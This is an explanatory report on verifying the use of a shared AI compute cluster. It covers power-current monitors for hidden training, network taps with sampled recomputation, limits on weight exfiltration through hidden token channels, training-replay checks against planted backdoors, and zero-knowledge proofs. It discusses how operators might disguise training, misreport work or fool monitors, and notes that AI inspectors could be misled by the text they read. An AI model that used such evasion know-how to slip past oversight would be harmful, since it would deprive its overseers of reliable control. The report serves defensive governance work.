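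Even with these checks, Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider capping capabilities work at 15 per cent of a company's computing. A company that started at 66 per cent would have to give up more than three-quarters of that computing. They estimate that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under such pressure. But they published the plan quickly and say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

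If the 6 per cent refers to all the computing, it comes to about 200,000 GPU-hours a fortnight on the 10,000-GPU cluster, or 600 GPUs running continuously. Two jobs the size of the 96,000-GPU-hour training run would fit inside that margin. Regulators who want to slow down an industry may tolerate an error of this size, but co-owners might find it too large, since a small member's entire share could be 5 per cent.

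### Reading the current from outside

The operator controls the software that produces both the workload log and the GPUs' own power readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator could forge those readings or replay old ones. They instead clamped a coil, which a verifier could own, around a GPU's power cables. The coil detects changes in the current from the magnetic field around the cables, so it doesn't need the operator's software. The verifier needs physical access to fit the coil, and probably has to monitor it on site afterwards.

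Training leaves a recognisable pattern in the current because each training step ends with an update to the model's weights, during which the GPU spends more of its time moving data in memory and draws less power. Inference has no such update. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads on one NVIDIA H200 and trained a classifier on labelled examples. The classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data.

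The classifier was less reliable when the operator disguised training in a way that its examples didn't include. It still caught three of the four disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, but the hardest only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. An extra rule aimed at the update raised that figure to at least 98 per cent.

A verifier can't prepare examples of every disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore tests a method that learns only what the declared work looks like and flags everything else. It also used one H200 with a probe on its power supply. The AI model had 168 million weights, about a fiftieth as many as the Llama model that Schnabl and colleagues audited in an enclave. Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of recordings while the GPU was idle, training or running inference, plus some non-AI work. The method has four steps:

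1. The verifier records the GPU doing only declared work, which in the experiment meant reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. These recordings are the reference.
2. Software divides the recordings into five-second windows and describes each with 25 measurements of the signal's shape. From these, it learns to score how unusual a new window is.
3. Separate recordings of declared work set the threshold, so that about 5 per cent of their windows score above it.
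4. During monitoring, the software scores a new window every second. It raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training hidden in five different ways, although it had learned from no examples of training. In a separate test, Kimpson hid episodes of training, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds for those that set off a new alarm.

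The monitor also raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the GPU was idle for nearly all of that time and ran declared inference for less than half an hour, so Kimpson can't rule out a rate of several false alarms per hour during inference. Even one per 8.8 hours would be too many on a large cluster with a monitor on every GPU, because 10,000 monitors would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day.

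An alarm shows only that the GPU did something unlike its declared work. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time when the GPU ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent cause. Co-owners would need to agree on who investigates an alarm and how quickly the user has to explain it.

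### When the reference is wrong

The reference is the weak point of Kimpson's method, because the verifier has to make it on the operator's hardware, where the operator controls what runs. If the reference leaves out a type of declared work, the monitor usually fails in an obvious way. In one test, Kimpson left out the idle recordings, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the GPU's idle time.

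A corrupt reference is more dangerous because it can fail silently. If the operator runs training while the verifier is recording, the software may learn to accept training as normal. The monitor can then miss hidden training later but raise no alarm on declared work, so it appears to work well. Kimpson also produced a silent failure without any cheating. The recordings that the software learned from didn't match those used to set the threshold, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

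Kimpson draws several lessons for verifiers:

- They should witness the recordings and make sure that the operator can't train during them.
- They should record on several days. A short reference from one session wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.
- They should test the monitor with training that they run openly. The working monitor flagged all of it, while the one that had failed through a mismatch flagged 0.17 per cent.

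A monitor that passes that last test may still miss training that looks more like the declared work than ordinary training does. Kimpson therefore wants verifiers to include test cases that are hard to distinguish from declared work.

Kimpson notes that nuclear arms control has a similar problem: inspectors can check warheads against a template, but they first have to establish that the template is a real warhead. Co-owners are better placed than most treaty inspectors to watch the recordings being made, because their contract can give every member the right to attend. They would have to attend often, because a busy cluster would need recordings for every type of declared work, and Kimpson's reference covered only one small model. The experiment didn't test how the cost of making recordings would grow, or whether one probe could monitor several GPUs.

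### Comparing the log with the current

A log and a current probe can each reveal errors that the other would not. If the log lists a group of GPUs as idle from two to four in the morning, but their probes pick up the pattern of heavy work, the log entry must be wrong or incomplete. The probe readings alone couldn't have shown this, because they don't include what the user declared. They also can't identify the user, the code or the dataset, which an auditor would look up in the log.

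Checking logs against power readings makes cheating harder. A false log entry is easy to write, but the operator would also have to make the GPU's activity look consistent with it. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. Kimpson also cites earlier work with two colleagues, in which they found that power readings set a much tighter limit on hidden computing if the verifier can rerun the declared work.

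To make the comparison, co-owners would need to know which GPUs each job used, but Dean and Larsen's entries list only the GPU type. Co-owners would also want someone other than the operator to hold the probe's recordings. Lucid Computing's testbed is due to compare job descriptions with power readings on 16 GPUs. Network records could provide another independent check.

The comparison works best when the declared work is inference or idle time. Kimpson's experiment treated all training as prohibited, but much of the declared work on a shared training cluster will be training. Kimpson didn't test whether current readings could be used to tell a declared training run from a different one. A member that misreported what it was training might therefore produce a current trace that raised no suspicion, and the auditor would have to find the difference in the code and data.

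Neither kind of evidence identifies the model that a training run produced. Dean and Larsen's log lists the model in entries for inference and monitoring, but its R&D entries list only the input code and datasets. Kimpson's monitor can't show that training produced a model at all. It flagged every window of a run that discarded all its updates, as it did with ordinary training. A co-owner could have an accurate log and a matching trace of electrical current for the whole run and still receive weights other than the ones it produced.

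## Recorded network traffic and sampled recomputation

A record of the cluster's network traffic could give co-owners independent evidence of a job's inputs and outputs, which workload logs and current probes don't provide. This is possible because data must enter the building and results must leave it, normally through a limited number of cables. Several researchers propose recording what passes through these cables and later rerunning a small random sample of the work. Unlike flexHEG, their designs don't need a processor that rival states both trust.

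### From the cable to the rerun

Suppose a member of a shared cluster uses it to run a model that answers questions from outside users. The proposals would check this workload in roughly the same way:

1. A network tap, a device that copies the signals in a cable, records the questions going in and the answers coming out.
2. The tap computes a hash of each stretch of traffic and sends only these hashes to the verifier, as commitments.
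3. The prover stores the traffic itself.
4. Days or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
5. The prover puts the matching traffic into a secure computer room, along with the model and details of its software. Computers there check the traffic against the hashes, run the model on the same questions and compare the answers.
6. Only the result of the check leaves the room.

The prover has to commit to all its records before it knows which ones the verifier will pick, so it can't falsify only those. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a dishonest prover would have to guess what future software will be able to detect.

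*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) distinguishes three ways a check can go wrong. If the stored traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, the prover has failed outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the prover may have misdescribed the workload or its settings, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers in the room produce conflicting results, no result leaves the room and an investigation begins.

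The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the cluster. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya gives these figures:

| Checks | Chance of finding one if 1% are false | Chance of finding one if 0.1% are false |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
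| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Random sampling catches large violations more reliably than small ones. Suppose a member lies about a four-hour job that fills the whole cluster, and traffic is even throughout a 30-day month. The job accounts for about 0.56 per cent of the month's records, so 300 random checks have an 81 per cent chance of including part of it. If the job used only a hundredth of the cluster, even 3,000 checks would have only about a 15 per cent chance of including any of it.

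### Three designs from 2026

Cankaya's overview covers every step from the network tap to the final result. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published it as a working draft to invite corrections. The overview assumes the hardest case, in which the prover and the verifier are rival governments with the best hackers in the world and neither accepts the other's chips. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

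In this design, each side relies on its own computers, and both need to inspect only simple optical parts. One such part is a fibre splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that both carry the same signal. It contains no software, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. When the verifier's tap sends out a hash, a splitter gives the prover an identical copy. The prover can then compute the hash from its own record and confirm that the tap sent nothing else.

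The secure room has at least three sets of computers: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. They use different parts and software so that they are unlikely to share a weakness. Every set receives the same data, and a result leaves the room only if they all agree. The powerful AI chips that rerun the computation needn't be trustworthy. A small trusted device gives them the recorded question but not the recorded answer, so a compromised chip can't repeat what the prover claimed.

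Cankaya also proposes that AI inspectors in the room read the sampled work and judge whether its purpose was allowed. Co-owners might prefer this to a human auditor who reads everyone's secrets. But an AI inspector may raise false alarms or be misled by the text it reads, and Cankaya lists both as open problems.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a much more detailed design for the recording equipment but leaves recomputation to other work. All traffic between the cluster and the outside world would pass through a Secure Gateway Device, which would record and clean it. Someone could hide information in details of network messages that don't affect their meaning, such as their exact timing, so the device would replace these details with standard or random values.

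If one side chose the random values alone, it could hide a message in them too, so the two sides choose them together. Each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. Neither side can steer the result, because each has to commit before it sees the other's number.

Cankaya and colleagues also estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs answering users' questions at full capacity for a year would send out about 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes), which the prover would have to store. They put the cost of the disks at about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. They deliberately chose wasteful assumptions, so the real figure should be much lower. At the same rate, disks for a 10,000-GPU cluster would cost about €2.25 million.

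A hash protects a very short message poorly, because the verifier could hash every likely message and look for a match. The proposed remedy is to hash a longer stretch of traffic each time. Co-owners would need to agree on the length in advance, since a longer stretch also means rerunning more work at each check.

The third design comes from a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*. All traffic passes through a "verifier interlock", which records commitments to the encrypted traffic. The verifier then asks the prover to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts a randomly chosen output well. The prediction needn't be perfect, but the better it is, the less information from an undeclared workload the output could contain.

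### How much information could leave unexplained

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a long list. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of an open model whose list has about 152,000 tokens. Someone who could choose that model's tokens freely could hide about 17 bits of information in each one, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

If a rerun of the approved model predicts every token of an answer exactly, then the recorded question and the model fully determine the answer, so it can't be carrying the result of another workload. In practice, a rerun predicts most tokens with near certainty and leaves a little uncertainty about the rest, and the amount of uncertainty limits how much information anyone could hide in the answer.

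Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues measured this limit in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). Their check left a thief less than 0.5 per cent of the 17 bits available in each token, or about 0.1 bits, with a false alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, a thief would need about ten tokens to send one yes-or-no answer.

This is a big improvement, but a large cluster produces a lot of tokens. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a thief controls every output of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. The unexplained part would total about 40 million bits per second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. With 10,000 GPUs at the same rate, the theft would take about 46 days, whereas without the check it could take about six and a half hours.

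The limit applies only to data that leaves through the recorded cables. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device doesn't directly prevent an undeclared workload from running. It makes the results hard to take out, which is a strong deterrent if the result is a large model but a weak one if it is a short answer.

A co-owner may also be entitled to take the joint model home, in which case the whole file would leave openly. The owners would have to check the file's hash every time it leaves, because a random sample of the traffic could miss it.

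### Prototypes, precedents and costs

Much of this has not been built yet. Cankaya and colleagues have run the Secure Gateway Device only as a simulation, which handled about 39 million bits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries roughly 2,500 times as much, at 100 billion bits per second. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* also sketches a plan for a prototype.

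Many of the parts already exist. Researchers have built equipment that cleans traffic at 100 billion bits per second, and Cankaya notes that the German stock exchange company Deutsche Börse used 60 specialised devices to record traffic on its Frankfurt network. The secure room has a precedent in nuclear arms control, where a system called CIVET analyses radiation measurements from a warhead with software that both sides developed, then shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed. But CIVET's software is much simpler than a program that reruns a large AI model.

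The taps should be cheap. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that tapping only the data centre's links to the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the cost of the data centre. Tapping the much faster links between the cluster's own chips would cost an estimated 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. For a $3 billion cluster, that is less than $300,000 for the external links, or about $6 million to $45 million for the internal ones.

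A training cluster might need taps on its internal links, which cost more than taps at its edge. In an inference cluster, a few hundred chips can work as a separate unit. A tap at the edge of each unit would record readable questions and answers, mixed with file transfers, control messages and other traffic. Cankaya lists the actual mix as an open research question. In a training run, thousands of chips exchange huge tables of numbers. For training, Cankaya's overview offers the choice of tapping only the edge of the whole cluster or tapping the internal links and recording random samples. With taps only at the edge, the verifier would see just the data and code going in and the weights coming out, perhaps months later.

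### Where to do the recomputation

The party that reruns the work has to see it, so it matters where the computers are and who controls them. The ICML paper gives three options. The prover can rerun the work inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier can rerun it inside an enclosure that the prover controls, or the prover can supply a zero-knowledge proof so that the verifier doesn't have to rerun it.

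Harack and colleagues propose a "neutral mutually verified data center" that the parties would build, maintain and guard together, and use only for sensitive checks. Neither side would have access to the data inside. The commitments it checks could come from network equipment, chips with confidential computing, or both. If the parties used both, a cheat would have to defeat two systems that depend on different suppliers.

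They are hopeful about the network equipment, since engineers might design and install it within months and could make it with older, simpler chip technology. But they see many unanswered questions about the difficulty and cost of using it at scale, and they list a realistic plan for the neutral data centre among the research still to do. In a 2024 review of verification methods for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart said mutually trusted infrastructure would be hard to achieve.

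Joint ownership of a single cluster removes one difficulty, which is deciding how many secure rooms to build. In a treaty covering many data centres, Cankaya would prefer a room at each site, so that even encrypted secrets never leave it. But every extra room is another place where secrets might leak, and with fewer rooms the parties would have to move secrets between sites. Co-owners of a single cluster need only one room, which Cankaya thinks could be as small as three server racks. They can also inspect the room and its wiring before anyone brings in a secret.

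Neutrality is harder to achieve. The owners may control the room together, but the operator runs the building around it, which is in one member's country. Harack and colleagues point out that the location of such equipment affects how states view the risk of a partner leaving the agreement. If the host country expelled the other owners from a shared cluster, it would keep the room and everything in it. The owners could put the room in a neutral country instead, but they would then have to send their secrets there.

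These designs also assume a single prover that owns and operates the hardware. On a shared cluster, one member may submit a workload that another member's company runs. The designs don't specify who would then store the traffic, or how to tell whether the user or the operator caused a mismatch. Baker and colleagues warn that storing the traffic also raises confidentiality concerns, particularly when it includes users' data. A member could reasonably object to an operator keeping a year of the member's conversations with a model.

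Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the shared room, and proving only a sample of the computations, rather than all of them, makes this approach more practical. Cankaya uses the same published figure as Baker and colleagues, 803 seconds for one AI chip to prove one step. At that speed, a chip can produce about 108 proofs a day, so 100 GPUs in a cluster of 200,000 could produce about 11,000. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules.

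On a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, setting aside ten would allow only about 1,100 proofs a day, which raises the figure to about 0.28 per cent. That may be good enough for a rule about the cluster's general use, though again it wouldn't reliably find a single bad request. The estimate is for inference with a model of 13 billion weights, and Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much computation for a model 100 times larger. No one has yet worked out how to reproduce an AI chip's rounding exactly inside such a proof.

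### When a rerun gives a slightly different answer

AI chips work with rounded numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. For example, a chip that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A language model does billions of such additions, and a tiny difference occasionally changes which token it chooses.

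A dishonest prover could blame rounding for a mismatch that had another cause. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) offers a way to remove this excuse. In its experiments, inference software gave identical results, down to the last bit, when the conditions stayed the same. The prover therefore has to record those conditions:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
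- how the software divides the work among chips
- the software versions
- how many requests the chips process together

Only the last of these changes from moment to moment during inference, and it can be recorded as a single number. The check then becomes pass or fail. The rounding is also useful because it helps identify the hardware and software that produced the answer.

A rerun doesn't need the same type of chip. Cankaya wrote software that imitates the original chip's order of calculation and demonstrated it on a model with 4 billion weights. The software isn't yet efficient, and the computation it needs for much larger models will depend on how many samples the verifier checks. The prover's software must also avoid calculations whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. This looks achievable for inference, since the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software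 that gives repeatable results for a leading model and reports little loss of speed. Rerunning part of a training run raises further problems.

Some mismatches will still have innocent causes, such as a faulty memory chip. Cankaya warns that excusing every mismatch as a fault makes cheating safe, but that the agreement will soon collapse if the parties treat every fault as cheating. The owners need a step-by-step procedure for investigating a mismatch until they can tell whether it was a fault or cheating. Cankaya leaves that procedure for later work, so co-owners who adopted the system today would have to negotiate it themselves.

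### Other routes out of the cluster

Network records are complete only if the recorded cables are the only way to communicate with the cluster. Cankaya's overview therefore requires continuous monitoring of the people who enter, the equipment they touch, the taps' wiring and the outside of the building. Sensors would also check for suspicious radio or sound signals. Cankaya thinks hidden communication can realistically be kept below a few thousand bits per second, but not eliminated. At 1,000 bits per second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but leaking a short secret could take less than a second.

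On a shared cluster, someone other than the operator would have to do much of this monitoring. The job would be permanent and more demanding than counting servers or checking seals, but the owners would have to do it at only one site.

The approach also assumes that a cheater wants to stay hidden. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, is greater than the expected gain. This reasoning is sensible for a member that wants to keep using the cluster for years. But the approach gives no protection against a host that has decided to seize the machine, because that host no longer cares about getting caught.

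Training spread over several sites is also difficult to verify, because the sites exchange far more data than a cluster sends to its users, and the verifier would have to account for all of it. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models this way with little loss of efficiency, which would mean that verification has to cover small data centres too. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers includes one that assesses how seriously such training threatens the control of computing and suggests countermeasures. Co-owners would face this problem if they divided their machine between countries, as the European rules for gigafactories allow.

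Limits on network speed are a simpler alternative to recording. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* explains that these limits concern only the amount and rate of communication, whereas taps usually collect the contents of that communication. A low limit on the cables leaving the building would slow the theft of a model and make it harder to use the cluster in a larger training run elsewhere. It would reveal less about the members' work than a tap, but it couldn't show whether a declared workload was the real one.

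Another proposal, in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, is to check for a property that inference workloads naturally have and frontier training necessarily lacks. A verifier could then rule out frontier training without seeing confidential information. This could suit a cluster reserved for inference. It would be much less useful on a training cluster, where the owners expect large training runs and want to know which ones took place.

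None of the three designs can account for undeclared chips, which Cankaya and colleagues explicitly exclude from their scope. In a shared building, the owners can count the chips and trace every cable to check that it passes through a tap. But if a member lawfully takes a copy of the model and runs it on its own chips elsewhere, the taps will have recorded only that the file left the building.

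## Proving which model a training run produced

A co-owner can compare the hash of the weights it receives with the recorded hash, but it still needs evidence that the recorded weights came from the agreed run, and that the run used the agreed data and program and roughly the declared amount of computing. Workload logs and current probes don't provide that evidence.

### Shavit's training transcript

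In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed using recomputation to get evidence of which model a training run produced. The prover keeps a training transcript, an ordered list of saved snapshots of the weights with the data, program and settings that led from each one to the next. A verifier can then rerun the training between a few pairs of consecutive snapshots.

This connects a model to its data, because training on different data would normally produce different weights. It also connects the finished model to the start of the run, because each snapshot has to follow from the one before it. But whoever retrains an interval needs a machine that can hold the whole model, and that machine handles the prover's weights and data.

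A zero-knowledge proof would keep both secret. Shavit thought such techniques "cannot efficiently execute computationally intensive programs" like long training runs on models with billions of weights. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) quotes this passage and disputes it. Another group kept the spot checks and made each piece of retraining small enough to fit inside a TEE.

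### Replaying one block at a time

In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), Jin, Zhang and colleagues built and tested AFTUNE, a system for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. A customer sends data and settings to a cloud company, which fine-tunes a model whose weights the customer may never see. The customer wants to know that the company did the work as agreed and didn't plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. On a shared cluster, the customer would be a member with a job to run, and the company would be the operator.

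Replaying even a short stretch of training takes a lot of memory. The TEE in these tests had 16 gigabytes, while the largest model's weights fill about 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Training also needs memory for the data it is working on, the corrections it is about to make and the optimiser state (running figures that help decide how far to change each weight).

AFTUNE therefore divides the work in two directions. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and training repeats this over many steps. A block covers a few neighbouring layers over a few successive steps, for example four layers for eight steps. The procedure is as follows:

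1. The company publishes a hash of the starting model, and the customer fixes the data and settings.
2. During training, the company saves the numbers that cross the edges of each block. These are the results that pass up from one layer to the next, the corrections that pass back down, and the weights and optimiser state at the block's first and last steps. It sends the customer their hashes.
3. Afterwards, the customer chooses which blocks to check. The company couldn't have known the choice while it was training.
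4. A TEE at the company's site loads one chosen block, checks the saved numbers against the hashes and repeats the calculation. It compares the results with the saved ones, allowing for small rounding differences.
5. The TEE sends the customer the outcome of the check, and the weights stay inside.

The numbers leaving one block are the numbers entering the next, so the company stores and hashes them once. If every block passed, the customer would have checked an unbroken path from the starting model to the finished one. A co-owner entitled to the weights could then hash its own copy and compare the result with the hashes from the last step.

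The largest model that Jin and colleagues tested was Qwen2.5-14B, which has about 14 billion weights. Training it on 2,048 examples took 114 seconds without AFTUNE. With it, the cost depended on the size of the blocks:

| Block size | Extra training time | Data to store | Time to check one block |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 layers × 4 steps | 32% | 315 GB | 25 seconds |
| 4 layers × 8 steps | 19% | 214 GB | 58 seconds |
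| 4 layers × 16 steps | 14% | 165 GB | 84 seconds |

Most of the extra time is spent computing hashes. The storage requirement is more striking, because the 2,048 examples, in batches of 16, make only 128 steps. At the lowest rate in the table, 100,000 such steps would produce about 129 terabytes of data. These tests also used a simple training algorithm, which has less optimiser state to save than the ones developers usually choose for language models.

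Jin and colleagues suggest two ways to save space. The company can send the hashes for a completed stage, learn which blocks the customer wants to check and delete the rest. Or it can keep only the hashes and repeat the whole run when the customer asks for a check, which doubles the computing. A co-owner might accept that for a short job but is unlikely to for one that occupied the cluster for three months.

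### How many blocks to check

Checking everything would take far longer than the training. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, and each block covers four layers and eight steps, so the short test run contains 192 blocks. One TEE would need about three hours to check them all. Several TEEs could share the work without taking GPUs away from other jobs, but customers would normally check only a sample.

In an example from Jin and colleagues, a company tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks ten at random, which gives the customer about a 65 per cent chance of picking at least one bad block. If the company had tampered with only one block, the chance would be 1 per cent, which is poor protection for a co-owner that fears a small, deliberate change to the joint model.

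A customer with a specific concern can do better by choosing the blocks most relevant to it. To check that nobody altered the training data, for example, it can examine the blocks at the bottom of the stack, where the data enters the model. The test run has 16 of these, and one TEE could check them all in about 15 minutes. The company doesn't know in advance what the customer will look for, so it can't count on the other blocks going unchecked.

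The allowance for rounding might also let a dishonest company make a small change undetected. When Jin and colleagues tested this for training, the smallest weight changes that produced a backdoor were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences. Inference was less secure because, in a common 16-bit number format, harmless differences were too large for the check to be reliable, so they recommend at least 32 bits. An operator would then have to run the model at a higher precision than it otherwise might so that others could check its answers.

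### What block replay assumes

Jin and colleagues assume that nobody has broken into the TEE, which is less safe to assume when a state controls the building. They also assume that the customer can trust the hash of the starting model. If someone has tampered with that model, even a perfect record of the fine-tuning won't reveal it. Co-owners who train a model from scratch would need to agree on its initial weights, which are mostly random numbers, before the run begins.

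They consider it impractical to run a whole training job inside TEEs. It was on the processors they used, where a small image model took about 31 times as long to train. NVIDIA's newer GPUs make the choice less obvious, because protected training took only 11 to 24 per cent longer on the single server that Asad and Grunseid tested. Block replay still has the advantage that the training chips don't need a TEE, so co-owners could use chips from a maker that doesn't offer one. It also produces a record of the run, which a protected GPU doesn't do by itself.

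AFTUNE hasn't yet been tested at anything like the scale of a frontier training run. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, about 29 times as many as Qwen2.5-14B. Co-owners could use AFTUNE sooner for smaller jobs, such as adapting the joint model to one member's language. It would suit these jobs well because the member usually supplies the data.

### A zero-knowledge proof of training

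Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues agree with Baker and colleagues that older systems were far too slow and exposed the model's architecture. VeriLoRA, the most advanced of these for training, took about 250 seconds to prove a single step of a light form of fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights.

The paper traces the trouble to two features of the older systems. First, zero-knowledge methods use exact arithmetic, so engineers had to convert the model into a form that a GPU doesn't run. The resulting proof covered a slightly different calculation, which matters when the aim is to show what a particular GPU did. Second, the older systems tried to prove the whole computation at once.

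The new design would prove only the steps that an auditor selects, and it would reproduce the GPU's own rounding. It relies on a Merkle tree, which is built by hashing each piece of data, then combining the hashes in pairs and hashing the results until only one hash is left. Someone who has published that last hash can later prove that a piece belonged to the original data without revealing the other pieces. For a billion pieces, the proof needs only about 30 additional hashes.

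A training run would go through these stages:

1. Before the run, the trainer publishes a single hash that covers the model's architecture, the dataset and the initial weights. An opening proof ties this commitment to the cluster that will do the work.
2. At every step, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer. The trainer publishes these in a chain, so that it can't change an earlier entry unnoticed.
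3. Taps on the network between servers record the traffic independently. Without them, the trainer could produce a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.
4. The auditor signs the end of the chain to freeze it, and only then reveals the random choice of steps to check.
5. The trainer loads the saved weights for a chosen step and repeats that step on its own GPUs.
6. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that runs a program and proves that it ran correctly, receives the results in secret. It checks that they match the published hashes, then checks a random selection of the arithmetic.

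The auditor sees the proof but not the weights, the data or the architecture. Hiding the architecture would be an improvement for rival co-owners, and each could check the proof on its own premises.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prefer taps that the auditor owns and installs. A network card that signs its own records would be easier to add to an existing cluster, but it is more vulnerable to tampering with its software or supply chain. Either kind of tap would record traffic between servers but not between GPUs inside one server.

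### Data rules and limits on computing

The trainer could also commit in advance to rules about the run, and the system would prove throughout training that the run followed them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention rules on the type of training, filters on the data's content, and limits on compute. A data filter would go further than a hash of the dataset, which can't show what the files contain, but the proof couldn't rule out content that the filter missed.

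They expect limits on computing to be the first use. A common estimate for a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

For the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of around 10^25 operations, and regulators currently depend on developers' own reports to apply it. On a shared cluster, a member might have permission to use a certain number of operations for a run, and the others could check that the run stayed within that limit.

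The proof would cover only the declared run, so the owners would still have to balance the GPU-hours for the cluster as a whole.

### A low estimate and a long list of open problems

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an overhead of about 2 to 10 per cent, or $2 million to $10 million, for a $100 million training run like that of Llama 3.1. Most of this comes from making the training repeatable down to the last bit, which added 1.6 to 8.2 per cent in a test with a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s. They estimate that hashing would add another 0.5 to 1.5 per cent with better software. Their current version adds 1.6 to 3.3 per cent.

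Each copy of the weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so keeping the copies from the last 100 steps would need 81 terabytes of storage, which is modest for such a cluster. To let the auditor choose from the whole run, the trainer would have to keep every copy or be able to recreate the missing ones exactly.

They describe their overhead as roughly five orders of magnitude below the estimate from Baker and colleagues. But that estimate measures the work of proving a computation, while the new figure measures the extra work during training and excludes the work of producing proofs for the steps that the auditor selects. The design may well require far less work overall, because it proves so few steps, but the comparison exaggerates how much more efficient proving itself has become.

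The design also leaves out much of what frontier developers do. It covers dense pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, on a single site. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts at a task. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think both could be added without a new design. They started with pre-training because every later version of a model depends on it.

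Even for dense models, one common way of dividing each layer among several GPUs is hard to make repeatable. Existing settings that make it repeatable reduce the communication speed between those GPUs by 64 to 89 per cent, and the proposed replacement is still only a design. The paper lists 13 open problems, including this one. Another, which it describes as central, is matching the traffic a tap records to the numbers the GPUs were computing.

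They think a deployable proof of concept could be ready within about 36 months, by mid-2029, when a cluster bought today would be getting old. They expect special verification chips to take six to ten years. The designers of flexHEG were more optimistic and thought that adding parts to existing servers might take two to four. Buyers who want such proof could order space for taps now, but they shouldn't count on having it for their first model.

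### FlashProve and the source of an answer

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare announced FlashProve, a working prototype for inference that proves that a particular model gave a particular answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that without such a proof, a user can't tell whether a routing service has substituted a cheaper model or an attacker has altered the answer.

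The provider first makes a commitment to the model's weights. For each answer, it then produces a zkSNARK, a compact kind of zero-knowledge proof, which the user checks against that commitment. The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures:

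| Task | Cost |
|---|---:|
| Committing to the weights, once per model | About 39 minutes |
| Proving answers on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof on one processor thread | About 21 seconds |

Proving with FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference with a compressed 8-bit version of the model, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Baker and colleagues reported a ratio more than 5,000 times higher in 2025, though for a different model and set-up. An enclave still takes much less compute, but its users have to trust the hardware, whereas anyone can check a FlashProve proof on an ordinary computer without trusting the provider's chips.

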